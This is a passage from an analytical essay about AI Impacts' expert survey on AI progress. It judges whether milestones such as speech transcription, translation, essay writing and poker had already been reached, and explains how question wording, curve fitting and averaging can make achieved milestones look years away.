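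The survey's task doesn't include this complication, so it's fair to call the milestone met. The number of new classes matters more. When Fini and colleagues also tested UNO on a set of small pictures with 50 familiar classes and 50 new ones, its accuracy fell to 52.9%. They concluded that such methods weren't ready for practical use. Researchers were still working on the mixed version in October 2026, when *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) appeared.

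### Building a 3D scene from a video

In the 3D task, a system is given a short video of a scene and has to show the scene from "a substantially different angle". The survey's example is a walk through a house along a very different path. Levermore's table lists this as "Generate video from a photograph", which would be much harder because a single photo shows the scene from only one angle.

The strongest candidate is the neural radiance field, or NeRF, which Ben Mildenhall and colleagues introduced in March 2020. A NeRF stores one scene in a small neural network that takes a position and a viewing direction and gives the color and density at that point. To draw a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera into the scene and adds up the colors along it, giving the most weight to dense points that nothing blocks. It compares the result with a real photo and adjusts the network until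 the two match. It can then draw the scene from viewpoints that are not in the photos.

A video is a series of photos, and existing software could work out where the camera was for each one. But the first NeRFs mostly showed single objects, or scenes from a narrow range of positions, and each took a day or more to train. A different path through a house also reveals surfaces the original video never showed, which the system would have to generate.

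By February 2022, however, Nvidia had cut the training time to minutes, and a team from Waymo, Google and Berkeley had reconstructed a San Francisco neighborhood from 2.8 million images. A leading lab could very probably have managed the house tour within a year. Either of Alexander's two verdicts is defensible, because whether anyone had already demonstrated the task depends on how different the new angle has to be. By 2026, phone apps could turn a short video into a scene that users can explore from new angles, although they still do poorly on areas the video doesn't show.

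### Transcribing speech

Claims that computers transcribe speech as well as people date from about the time of the survey. In 2015, a system called Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on clear audiobook recordings, compared with 5.8% for people. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. In 2016, Microsoft claimed human parity on telephone conversations.

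*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI's paper on Whisper, explains why test results showing that speech recognition systems matched people were misleading. The systems had trained on recordings similar to those in the test, but the people they were compared with hadn't. Systems that matched a person on audiobooks made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings.

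OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of varied audio and tested it on each set of recordings without extra training on that set. To compare it with people, OpenAI sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. Four relied entirely on people, and their error rates were a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth also used software, and its error rate was 1.15 points lower than Whisper's.

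The milestone's standard is a typical person, who would probably make more mistakes than these professionals. But the task also requires "a variety of accents in a noisy environment", and OpenAI didn't choose the 25 recordings to test that combination.

Whisper's error rate varies widely with the type of recording. The older system in the table, wav2vec 2.0, had trained on audiobooks.

| Recordings | wav2vec 2.0 errors | Whisper errors |
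|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobooks | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Sentences read by volunteers | 29.9% | 9.0% |
| Interviews with African American speakers | 35.6% | 16.2% |
| Dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Meetings, with a distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

A typical person would also struggle to transcribe a recorded dinner party, so an error rate of 25.5% doesn't show that Whisper fails the milestone. In another test, OpenAI added pub noise to clear speech. Whisper beat all 14 other systems once the speech was less than ten times as powerful as the noise, but the test didn't include human transcribers.

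Alexander's original objection relied on *Is AI at human parity yet?* (Beaver, 2022), which cites average error rates of 32% to 59% for non-native speakers on commercial services. Those figures date from 2021, before Whisper. One commenter on Levermore's evaluation tried Whisper on a noisy recording with varied accents and thought it did worse than a typical person. But in *A deep dive exploration applying OpenAI's Whisper ASR to a PBS NewsHour*, the GDELT Project found Whisper's transcript of an October 2022 news broadcast more complete than the human captions.

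Later research supports Levermore on noise. According to *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, one study found that a later version of Whisper beat native listeners in most kinds of noise and matched them in pub noise, and this milestone requires only a match. The evidence on accents is more mixed. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that Whisper handles accents well but that its accuracy depends on the speaker's first language. *Assessing the Feasibility of Lightweight Whisper Models for Low-Resource Urdu Transcription* (2025) reports that even among native speakers, Whisper is more accurate for Americans and Canadians than for Britons and Australians.

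The milestone was probably feasible in June 2022, since OpenAI released Whisper three months later, but nobody had demonstrated it in full. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) found that two commercial services still got between 6% and 29% of words wrong on real English recordings, depending on the subject.

### Translation

The translation milestone also has a modest human standard. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, AI has to translate about as well as someone who speaks both languages fluently but has no skill in translating. It has to manage this with most kinds of writing and in most widely used languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

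Both graders marked the translation milestone as unmet in 2023, on very little evidence. Alexander had planned to count it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, one of whom had taken a university course in translation. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI did, but they were judging their own work. Levermore also pointed out that *Le Monde* used translation agencies and human editors alongside AI for its English edition, but a newspaper needs professional quality, which is more than the milestone requires.

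Another commenter found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than he did, except with idioms. Alexander eventually accepted Levermore's verdict but said translation was the milestone he was least sure about.

A fair test would have bilingual judges compare translations without knowing which came from a machine. Researchers had run such tests before the survey. In 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* that their system preserved meaning better than a professional agency when translating English news into Czech, though the agency's translations read more fluently. The study covered only one language pair and one type of text, but its human standard was well above the survey's. The milestone may therefore have been feasible by 2022, and the graders' verdict of "unmet" is one of their weaker ones. Leading chatbots in 2026 very probably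 meet the survey's standard for most popular languages.

### Answering questions and explaining moves

Alexander's judges credited ChatGPT with three question-answering milestones. Two of them require a system to answer "easily Googleable" questions better than an expert with internet access. One of these covers factual questions with short answers, such as what poison is in oleander plants, and the other covers open-ended questions, such as what it means if the lights dim when someone turns on the microwave.

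Both milestones require the system to find its answers on the internet. ChatGPT couldn't do this at launch, because it had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training. It also made things up. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, asked it for ten business ideas with the size of each market, and he reports in *I hope you weren't getting too comfortable* that every source it cited was invented. An expert with a search engine would rarely make that mistake, so the verdict that these two milestones had been met looks generous.

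An earlier OpenAI system, WebGPT, fits the description better. It was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted the pages it found, and OpenAI published its results in December 2021. Human judges compared its answers to open-ended questions with answers written by people using the same browser, and preferred WebGPT's 56% of the time. Those people weren't experts on each topic, so WebGPT didn't fully meet the milestone either, but OpenAI was close six months before the survey. Chatbots in 2026 routinely search the web and answer most such questions well, though they still make errors.

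The third milestone is giving "good answers" to factual questions with no definite answer, such as whether the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, is extinct. It has the lowest standard of the three, because the system doesn't have to beat an expert or search the web. A clear summary of the evidence would be enough. ChatGPT could write one, and current models meet the milestone easily. Yet respondents in 2022 expected it to take about twice as long as the other two, perhaps because they pictured a system that would settle such questions.

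The evidence that AI could explain a machine's moves in any computer game was weaker. Besides Levermore's two trials, Alexander cited Cicero, a Meta program that negotiated with human players in the board game Diplomacy. He had also played part of a chess game with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well until it began to make impossible ones.

Neither example quite matches the task. Cicero talked to other players to win their cooperation, and ChatGPT explained its own moves rather than those of a strong chess program. But the task only requires an explanation that feels "concise and complete to a layman". Taken literally, that doesn't require the explanation to be true, so a fluent and convincing story might qualify. In 2026, AI models can readily explain a game in plain language, but it is still hard to check whether an explanation matches a program's actual reasons.

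### The school history essay

The essay has to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". The survey's sample question is how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution. The dispute was about grades, since plagiarism detectors look for copied text and newly written text would usually pass.

Levermore took the lack of any public report of high marks as evidence against ChatGPT, and the reports he did find were mostly discouraging:

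- A high school teacher judged two of ChatGPT's history essays to be below average, at 9 out of 20 or lower.
- A university essay on social policy, put together from selected ChatGPT paragraphs, got a passing mark of 53.
- *The Guardian* reported that academics had generated exam answers worthy of full marks, but gave no source.

Readers pointed to a *New York Times* article about students' use of ChatGPT, but Levermore thought it quite likely that the student in the article hadn't let ChatGPT write the whole essay. One reader then tried the survey's own example, asking ChatGPT for its best 1,200 words on whaling and sending the result to a friend who taught history. The friend gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass for British students aged 14 to 16 but not a high grade.

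The historian Bret Devereaux argued in *Collections* (2023) that ChatGPT is of little use in essay writing.

Levermore changed his mind because of Mollick's test of Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which could search the web. Mollick asked for a 1,000-word essay on how an industry adopts innovations. ChatGPT produced "an empty shell of an essay", while Bing wrote pages of better material with real examples and a correct citation. In a post on 15 February 2023, Mollick called Bing's work "not perfect, but a huge leap".

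This is weaker evidence than the whaling test because the topic was business theory rather than history, and Mollick only suspected that Bing would get higher grades. Levermore accepted the evidence, but added that people tended to overestimate AI's essays and that he might be too.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, soon provided better evidence. Microsoft revealed in March 2023 that Bing had been running on it, and OpenAI reported that it got the top score on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, a test for American high school students that includes essays. Levermore later wrote that he thought GPT-4 met the milestone, though he hadn't looked into it in depth. Leading models in 2026 can easily write school essays that would earn high grades.

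### What labs could already do in summer 2022

Under the survey's one-year rule, any system that a leading lab finished by June 2023 shows what was feasible when the survey opened.

| System | Made public | Time from the survey's opening | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | December 2021 | 6 months before | Factual questions |
| Whisper | September 2022 | 3 months after | Transcription |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Under 6 months after | Unsettled questions, explaining moves |
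| Bing chatbot | February 2023 | 8 months after | Factual questions, school essay |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 9 months after | School essay |

The labs were even closer than the release dates suggest. According to OpenAI, the model underlying ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, before anyone took the survey. The remaining work was mostly training it to hold a conversation. GPT-4 finished its main training in August 2022, the month the survey closed.

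The lack of web access doesn't change the answer for factual questions. OpenAI had already connected one model to the web, and Bing combined a stronger model with web search within eight months. It is less certain that any of these systems could beat an expert on every easily searchable question, or explain every game. A grader who reads "any" strictly could reject both verdicts, and the release dates would then not be evidence that the tasks were feasible.

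If the verdicts are right, the correct answer in summer 2022 was zero years. Even a forecast that gave the exact date of ChatGPT's release would have been a few months late.

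## How the question and the averaging can make an achieved milestone look years away

A researcher who knows that AI has already reached a milestone can't easily say so in this survey. The questionnaire asks for a future date, the analysis turns each person's answers into a probability curve that starts at zero today, and the aggregate forecast averages those curves. Each of these steps can make an achieved milestone look years away. The median answer is calculated without the curves or the averaging, so neither can explain why the median wait for poker was five years in 2022.

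### The missing "already"

The fixed-probabilities question in AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire starts with "How many years until", which implies that none of the tasks is feasible yet. The words "within the next" in the fixed-years question imply this a little less strongly.

People often answer a question that contains a false assumption without correcting it. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew the story was about Noah and the researchers had warned them some questions contained mistakes. People also tend not to volunteer an answer that the question doesn't offer. In survey experiments that Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran at about the same time, the share of people who said they had no opinion typically rose by around 20 percentage points when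 the question offered that option.

One question in the 2022 survey avoids the problem. It asks respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their own area of AI has covered since they started working in it. Someone who thinks the area has already reached that level can answer 100%.

Soon after the 2022 results came out, a reader asked whether respondents had any way to say that human-level AI might already exist. A member of the team, replying in a personal capacity, said there was no special way, but respondents could take the possibility into account when they gave a date. They added that few respondents were likely to take it seriously, and that the analysis might sometimes assume human-level AI didn't exist yet. It was reasonable to assume in 2022 that human-level AI hadn't been achieved, but wrong to assume the same about the poker milestone.

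Respondents could still enter zero. Alexander reports that "a few respondents did", without giving a share. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone can count the zeros.

Someone who knew about Pluribus but felt odd writing zero would probably have written one year rather than five. The form of the question is more likely to produce long forecasts by making people doubt their reading of the task. A respondent who remembers Pluribus and is asked how many years it will take AI to win the World Series of Poker might conclude that the survey means something harder, such as a robot that sits at the table and reads its opponents' faces. The one-sentence description doesn't rule this out. Respondents who had just read the Go task, which excludes AlphaGo because it played too many practice games, had even more reason to suspect that the poker task was harder than it looked.

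AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to take the survey while saying aloud what they think the questions mean. In 2023, these interviews covered the new questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The poker question dates from 2016, when its assumption was still true, so interviews then couldn't have revealed the problem.

Alexander's comparison with the five ChatGPT milestones gives some evidence against a large effect. If the form had confused people mainly about finished tasks, the forecast waits for the three achieved milestones should have been unusually long. But their medians were three to five years, compared with four and a half to ten for the ChatGPT tasks. This is only a rough check, because the tasks differ in many other ways. AI Impacts, which already varies the wording of other questions at random, could run a better test by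 giving half the respondents an extra box marked "already feasible".

### Fitting a curve to "now"

To build the aggregate forecast, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma curve to each person's three answers. The curve starts at 0% today and rises towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers together determine how soon and how steeply it rises. The software finds the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the person's.

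This method breaks down if someone answers zero in all three boxes of the fixed-probabilities question. The answers mean that the chance has already passed 10%, 50% and 90%, but every gamma curve has a value of 0% today. The total error is therefore the same for all of them:

0.1² + 0.5² + 0.9² = 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.81 = 1.07

A curve that reaches 50% next week fits these answers exactly as well as one that reaches 50% in a century, so the result depends on how the software handles them. It could, for example, replace each zero with a very small number, which would give a curve that passes 50% almost at once. It could also drop the answers, which would leave out the people who knew most about the milestone.

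When Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2023 data, they recorded answers of "never" or "infinity" as a wait of 100 million years. They give no rule for "already" or for zeros. They removed answers written in words unless the meaning was unambiguous, so someone would have had to judge whether "already done" was clear enough to keep.

Converting calendar years into waiting times causes a problem when a respondent correctly gives a past year. Grace and colleagues subtracted 2023 from any number between 2000 and 3000, so an answer of "2019" for poker would become a wait of minus four years, which a gamma curve can't represent.

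The fixed-years question has a different problem. Very different curves fit three answers of 100% almost perfectly:

| When the curve reaches 50% | Shape of the curve | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Gradual | 99.90% |
| 5 years | Steep | 99.99% |
| 8 years | Very steep | 99.9998% |

All three curves are within a tenth of a percentage point of the respondent's answers, and the one furthest from what the respondent meant fits best of the three. No gamma curve reaches 100%, so there is no single best fit, and the date depends on where the software starts its search and when it stops.

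A respondent's small doubts can also make an achieved milestone look years away. Suppose a respondent is fairly sure that AI can already do the task but answers 90%, 99% and 100% in case the description means something harder. A gamma curve that reaches 50% after three years fits these answers almost exactly. Every curve has to start at zero, so the fit can't show that the respondent meant "90% likely today".

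### The 2024 reanalysis

Adamczewski examined the curve fitting in detail in his 2024 report. Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had helped run the survey, announced the report and its open-source software that December in AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The earlier analysis used notebooks that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order. Adamczewski's software lets other people reproduce the results and try different methods.

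He found that a gamma curve can match any two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. In more than 15% of cases, the fit was extremely poor. The software often matched two answers and ignored the third. One respondent thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

Adamczewski blames part of this on the squared differences, which give a gap of five percentage points the same weight everywhere. Such a gap hardly matters near 50%, but near 100% it can be the difference between a small doubt and almost none. He tried a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and it got rid of the worst fits.

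He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three answers. Neither change affected the aggregate forecast much, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

This is good evidence that curve fitting doesn't distort the forecasts for human-level AI and the automation of jobs, which his charts cover. It is weaker evidence about poker or image grouping, where more respondents would have had reason to answer "now". Even a flexible curve can't pass through 10%, 50% and 90% at the same moment, so answers of zero years for all three probabilities would still need a separate rule.

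### How averaging treats people who know

Suppose that 40% of respondents know that AI has reached a milestone, and that the software handles their answers correctly. The other 60% think there is a 50% chance within 10 years, 75% within 20 years and 87.5% within 30, so that the remaining doubt halves every decade. The average probability after *t* years is:

0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t/10)) = 1 − 0.6 × 2^(−t/10)

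This reaches 50% when 2^(t/10) = 1.2:

t = 10 × log₂(1.2) ≈ 2.6 years

The median answer is 10 years because the people who know the milestone has been achieved are still a minority. If their share *s* is below one half, the average probability reaches 50% after 10 × log₂(2 × (1 − *s*)) years.

| Share who answer "now" | Aggregate forecast (years) | Median answer (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 10 |
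| 10% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 4.9 | 10 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 10 |
| 49% | 0.3 | 10 |
| 51% | 0 | 0 |

The aggregate forecast falls steadily as more people learn of the achievement. The median answer stays at ten years until a majority know, then drops to zero. An unchanged median can therefore hide a large increase in how many people know.

In this example, averaging gives an earlier date than the median answer. But the aggregate forecast is still 2.6 years for a milestone that 40% of respondents know has been achieved. A bad fit can make this worse. If the software gave those respondents the steep five-year curve from the earlier table, the aggregate forecast would be 5.7 years.

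Averaging can also make the date later than the median answer. Suppose nobody knows about the achievement, and 60% of respondents expect a wait of five years while 40% expect 50, all with the same gradual type of curve. The median answer is five years, but the average curve takes almost ten to reach 50% because the second group adds little probability in the early years.

The two effects can hide each other. If half of the five-year group learned that AI had reached the milestone, 30% of all respondents would answer "now", but the median would still be five years and the aggregate forecast would be 5.9 years. A reader who saw only these two figures would have no reason to suspect that 30% of respondents knew AI had reached the milestone.

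The same calculation applies to a single person who is unsure what a task means. A respondent who thinks there is a 40% chance that Codex already meets the Python milestone, and who otherwise expects a ten-year wait, should write 2.6 years in the middle box. If they think the chance is 30%, they should write 4.9 years. Someone can know exactly what AI systems have done and still sensibly give a date several years away, as long as they think the task is probably harder than what those systems did.

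### Other ways to average

Adamczewski prefers the median curve to the average curve, although he has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. For human-level AI, the median curve starts below the average and later rises above it, so it gives a smaller chance of arrival by very early dates and a larger chance by distant ones.

The median forecast for an achieved milestone stays in the future until a majority of respondents know it has been achieved. If 40% answer "now", the published method still puts the milestone 2.6 years away, and Adamczewski's method puts it ten years away.

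He also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. This method turns each probability into odds (90% becomes 9 to 1), multiplies the odds of all *n* respondents together and takes the *n*th root. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so one person who was certain that AI could do the task would make the combined forecast 100%. If someone else answered 0%, the result would be undefined.

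Adamczewski couldn't use this method directly because many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%. He tried limiting the answers instead, for example by treating every answer above 90% as 90% and every answer below 10% as 10%. The table applies each method to the example in which 40% of respondents know.

| Method | Years until the forecast reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Median | 10.0 |
| Geometric mean of odds, limited to 10–90% | 3.0 |
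| Average of probabilities (the published method) | 2.6 |
| Geometric mean of odds, limited to 1–99% | 0.7 |
| Geometric mean of odds, no limits | 0 |

The second and third results are close, which fits Adamczewski's finding that the published method works roughly like one that ignores differences between probabilities below 10% or between those above 90%. He considers those limits extreme because the survey includes questions about 10% and 90%.

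None of these methods is right in general. Respondents who answer 100% may know something the others don't, or they may be overconfident. For the retail sales job, more than a quarter of respondents asked the fixed-years question gave a 100% chance of full automation within 50 years, though they had no way to look up the answer.

A single date hides this kind of disagreement, so Adamczewski's charts show the range of the middle half of respondents as well as the central forecast. For an achieved milestone, such a chart would be more informative than the median answer. If more than a quarter of respondents answered "now", the upper edge of the range would start at 100%, even if the central forecast was years away.

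### Which late dates this can explain

The choice of question form explains part of the difference between published dates. In 2023, the forecast for human-level AI was 17 years among people asked the fixed-probabilities question and 34 years among people asked the fixed-years question. The gap also appeared in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, where people asked for a date put human-level AI a median of 40 years away, while people asked for its probability in 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

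The same gap could explain the two published dates for Python, 2025 and 2027. If people who were asked the fixed-years question expected a wait of about nine years instead of three, and both groups had gradual curves, the average would be five years.

A fairly large minority of respondents could also have known that the poker and image-grouping milestones had been achieved, even though the aggregate forecasts in 2023 put them at most about five years away. In the example above, 40% of respondents knew, and the forecast was still between 2.6 and 5.7 years, depending on how the software fitted their answers. These forecasts alone can't show how many respondents were unaware of the achievements.

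The 2022 poker result is much harder to explain this way. Alexander's figure is apparently the median of roughly 50 numbers that respondents typed in, with no curve fitting or averaging. At least half of the respondents wrote five years or more. With so few answers, a different sample could easily have put that share 14 percentage points lower, but it would still have been more than a third.

Alexander suggests that respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for the difficulty of the task, whatever year they are asked. He found that the typical forecast moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. Asking for a number of years probably encourages this habit. The habit may explain why people who don't know about an achievement write "5", but not why someone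 who knows would, since they have no need to guess.

The remaining explanation is doubt about what the task means. This is plausible for Python, where the graders disagreed about "given only". A respondent who thought there was a 38% chance that Codex counted, and who otherwise expected a ten-year wait, would have given the median answer of three years. For poker, respondents would have had to think it about 70% likely that Pluribus fell short, even though all three of Alexander's judges thought it had succeeded.

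## Whether the late answers show that respondents did not know the state of the art

In 2022, three years after Pluribus beat professional poker players, the median respondent still expected AI to need another five years. Alexander concludes that the survey is "sometimes so wrong it fails to notice when things have already happened". Going from a late answer to an uninformed respondent takes four assumptions:

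1. AI had already achieved the task.
2. Respondents understood the task in the same way as the graders.
3. Respondents' answers stated what they believed.
4. Anyone who knew the state of the art would have answered zero.

If all four assumptions are true, a respondent who wrote "5" didn't know the state of the art. But each one fails for some tasks, and even for poker only the first is secure.

### Where the argument is weak

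Alexander reports a unanimous verdict for only one of the three achieved tasks, poker. The verdicts on image grouping and Python can be disputed, so late forecasts for those two tasks are weaker evidence about what respondents knew.

Respondents probably didn't always read the tasks as the graders did. Levermore and Alexander studied and discussed the wording, and still changed several verdicts. Respondents had perhaps two or three minutes for all their tasks. The poker description is short and has few details to misread, but it doesn't rule out a harder interpretation.

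The answers also aren't quite statements of belief. On the first page of the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts warned of "substantial uncertainties" and asked for "current best guesses". Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when AI would reach human level, and presumably even fewer had thought that much about when it would win at poker.

Alexander compares such answers to a 2010 poll in which more people supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than supported the same right for "homosexuals". He thinks people form an opinion when asked, so small changes in wording can change their answers. The 2016 survey contains a much larger effect of this kind. The forecast was 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that do the same for every occupation.

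Even if respondents improvised their answers and had no settled belief that poker was five years away, the answers suggest that many of them either weren't thinking of Pluribus or didn't think it counted. A respondent who remembered Pluribus and thought it was good enough would be unlikely to improvise "5".

### Unaware, unconvinced or not thinking of it

Some respondents may never have heard of Pluribus. In 2023, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so a large minority had probably started after Pluribus appeared in 2019. But *Scientific American* covered the result under the headline "Humans Fold: AI Conquers Poker's Final Milestone". NIPS, one of the two conferences whose authors received the 2022 survey, had also given the creators of Pluribus a best-paper award in 2017 for earlier work on poker.

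Others may have known about Pluribus and thought it fell short, for example because it hadn't played at a full table or with unequal stacks. These respondents would have known the state of the art but disagreed with the graders about what the task required.

A respondent could also know about Pluribus and not think of it while filling in the survey. Alexander quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, then an OpenAI employee, who hadn't updated his forecast on a question about general AI for two years. When Kokotajlo returned to it in spring 2022, he changed his mind mostly because he thought the question through again, and much less because of anything he had learned at work. If someone at a leading lab can keep an outdated forecast for two years, a respondent with less than a minute for each task can easily overlook a poker result.

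AI Impacts could distinguish between these explanations by describing Pluribus to half of the respondents before they give a date and asking the other half afterwards whether they had heard of it.

| Why the respondent wrote "5" | Date after a reminder | Had they heard of Pluribus? |
|---|---|---|
| Never heard of Pluribus | Earlier | No |
| Thought Pluribus fell short | About the same | Yes |
| Didn't think of Pluribus | Earlier | Yes |

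Nobody seems to have run this test. Some task descriptions mention earlier AI results, but old ones. The description of the 20-minute Atari task, for instance, mentions the original deep Q-network but not Agent57, so the questionnaire may have given respondents an outdated idea of the state of the art.

### What random assignment implies

Respondents were assigned tasks at random, regardless of their specialty. AI Impacts notes in its FAQ that this makes the people who answer each question an unbiased sample of all respondents. It also means that we can learn almost nothing about specialists from the median answer.

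Suppose 5% of respondents work on AI for games. Of the roughly 50 people who gave dates for poker in 2022, two or three would be specialists. If all the specialists had answered zero years, the median would hardly have moved, because it would have been at about the 47th percentile of everyone else's answers.

The late median therefore shows at most that many AI researchers didn't know about, or didn't use, a result from outside their specialty. A person can do excellent work on computer vision without following poker. It would be much more surprising if researchers who work on games had missed Pluribus, but the median can't show that.

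A breakdown by research field would help, but Grace and colleagues don't publish one. They compare respondents by region, time in the field, citations, publication venue, and work in academia or industry. Neither time in the field nor citations made a significant difference to forecasts of human-level AI, which suggests that general experience doesn't change forecasts much, though experience in the relevant specialty might.

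The survey asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, but apparently only a small share of them got the question. The comparison by time in the field covers 208 of the 1,714 people who forecast human-level AI, or about 12%. The seven game-playing tasks received about 1,750 answers in 2023. If 12% of those came from people who had named their area, and 5% of those people worked on games, only about ten answers would have come from specialists. A future survey could get many more by giving each respondent one task from their own field.

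### The five ChatGPT tasks

Alexander checks whether respondents gave late dates only because questions about finished tasks looked like tricks. He uses the five tasks that his judges credited to ChatGPT. Respondents had no reason to find these tasks strange, so he argues that if they had known the state of the art, they should have expected AI to do them very soon.

He doesn't name the five tasks, but he gives their waits as "five, four, five, 10, and nine years". His table of 2022 forecasts lists exactly five tasks as achieved in 2022. From top to bottom, their waits match his list, except for one of 4.5 years that he seems to have rounded down.

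| Task | Median wait in 2022 (years) | Doubts about including it |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting long lists | 5 | ChatGPT had seen sorting programs in training |
| Simple factual questions | 4.5 | ChatGPT couldn't search the web at launch |
| Open-ended factual questions | 5 | ChatGPT couldn't search the web at launch |
| Questions with no settled answer | 10 | Few |
| Explaining an AI's moves | 9 | The evidence covers only a few games |

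Sorting is a poor choice for this check because it belongs in the group only if ChatGPT counts and the 2020 algorithm that Levermore credits doesn't.

But the comparison doesn't depend on sorting, because the task that fits best, answering questions with no settled answer, had the longest wait of the five. Alexander's check therefore makes it unlikely that respondents understood near-term AI accurately and went wrong only because finished tasks confused them.

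The similar waits show that respondents treated a finished task much like an unfinished one, but they can't show that respondents did not know the state of the art. Nobody outside OpenAI could have looked up ChatGPT, so late answers on its five tasks may show only poor foresight. A late answer on poker, by contrast, had to come from a gap in knowledge, a lapse of memory or a different reading of the task.

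Someone who knows nothing about a task could sensibly guess that AI hasn't done it yet. According to the judges, AI hadn't met 29 of the 32 milestones when the survey opened, so this guess would have been right for about 90% of them.

Comparing the finished tasks' waits with those for the rest of the list is more informative. Two of the three finished tasks, image grouping and Python, were among only six of the 32 tasks with a median wait under five years. Three tasks chosen at random would include at least two of those six about 8% of the time, so this is a weak sign that respondents had some idea of progress on both. There is no such sign for poker, because its five-year wait was the most common one on the list.

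### A survey that supplied the state of the art

Another survey shows that people can underestimate AI progress even when they know the latest results. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports on a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people how well AI would score on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. Each question came with background information, including the best score so far.

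One benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take experts hours or days. When the survey opened on 30 November 2024, the best score was 2%. About three weeks later, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement.

These respondents could see the current score, so their error was in predicting future progress. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. In ESPAI, by contrast, respondents expected a longer wait for the poker milestone three years after Pluribus than three years before it.

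The research group Epoch AI compared all the benchmark forecasts with the results. The medians include answers from before and after the o3 announcement.

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
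| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were fairly good, but the background information may not be the reason. Respondents were forecasting only about a year ahead, and the questions were about scores on fixed tests, which are hard to interpret in different ways. The respondents were also unusual. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected human-level AI by 2030.

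Even the survey's organisers told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If people compiling the latest scores for a survey can overlook one, it isn't surprising that researchers overlook results outside their own field.

Another question helps to roughly separate outdated information from poor foresight. Respondents forecast the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, starting from a figure of $4.7 billion that was partly based on data several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

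The forecast was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw. Multiplying the true figure by 3.4 gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth. Epoch AI attributes even less of the error to the outdated figure, because many respondents described growth of two to three times a year, which would raise the true figure to at most $19.2 billion.

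ESPAI's answers can't be divided in this way, because nobody recorded what respondents took as their starting point.

### The same number of years, whenever someone asks

Alexander also offers an explanation that doesn't depend on any particular AI system. He begins with Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI tend to be about 30 years away whenever people make them. Thirty years is near enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will lead there.

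Alexander suspects that ESPAI respondents do something similar on a shorter scale. They give about three years for a task that sounds easy, five to ten for one that sounds moderately hard, and 50 for one that sounds very hard. This worked well in 2016, because AI did several of the moderately hard tasks about six years later, but in 2022 the same numbers were much too high.

The median shift of three years between the two surveys is about halfway between pure habit and a fixed date. But Alexander's table shows that few tasks moved by three years. They fall into four groups:

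| Change from 2016 to 2022 | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wait | 2 | Poker, Go |
| Same wait | 5 | Sorting long lists, half of Atari games |
| Shorter wait, but a later date | 20 | Speech transcription, 3D scenes |
| Earlier date | 5 | Python, the Putnam mathematics contest |

Only five tasks fit the habit exactly. The wait became shorter for 25 of the 32, so respondents had noticed some progress. For eight tasks, the median wait fell from exactly ten years to exactly five. People seem to choose from a few round numbers, but they don't always choose the same one.

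Forecasts for harder tasks fit the habit even less well. The forecast date moved 29 years earlier for proving publishable mathematical theorems and 24 years earlier for matching the best Putnam contestants. The aggregate forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2060, but it would have moved to 2067 if respondents had predicted the same wait as before.

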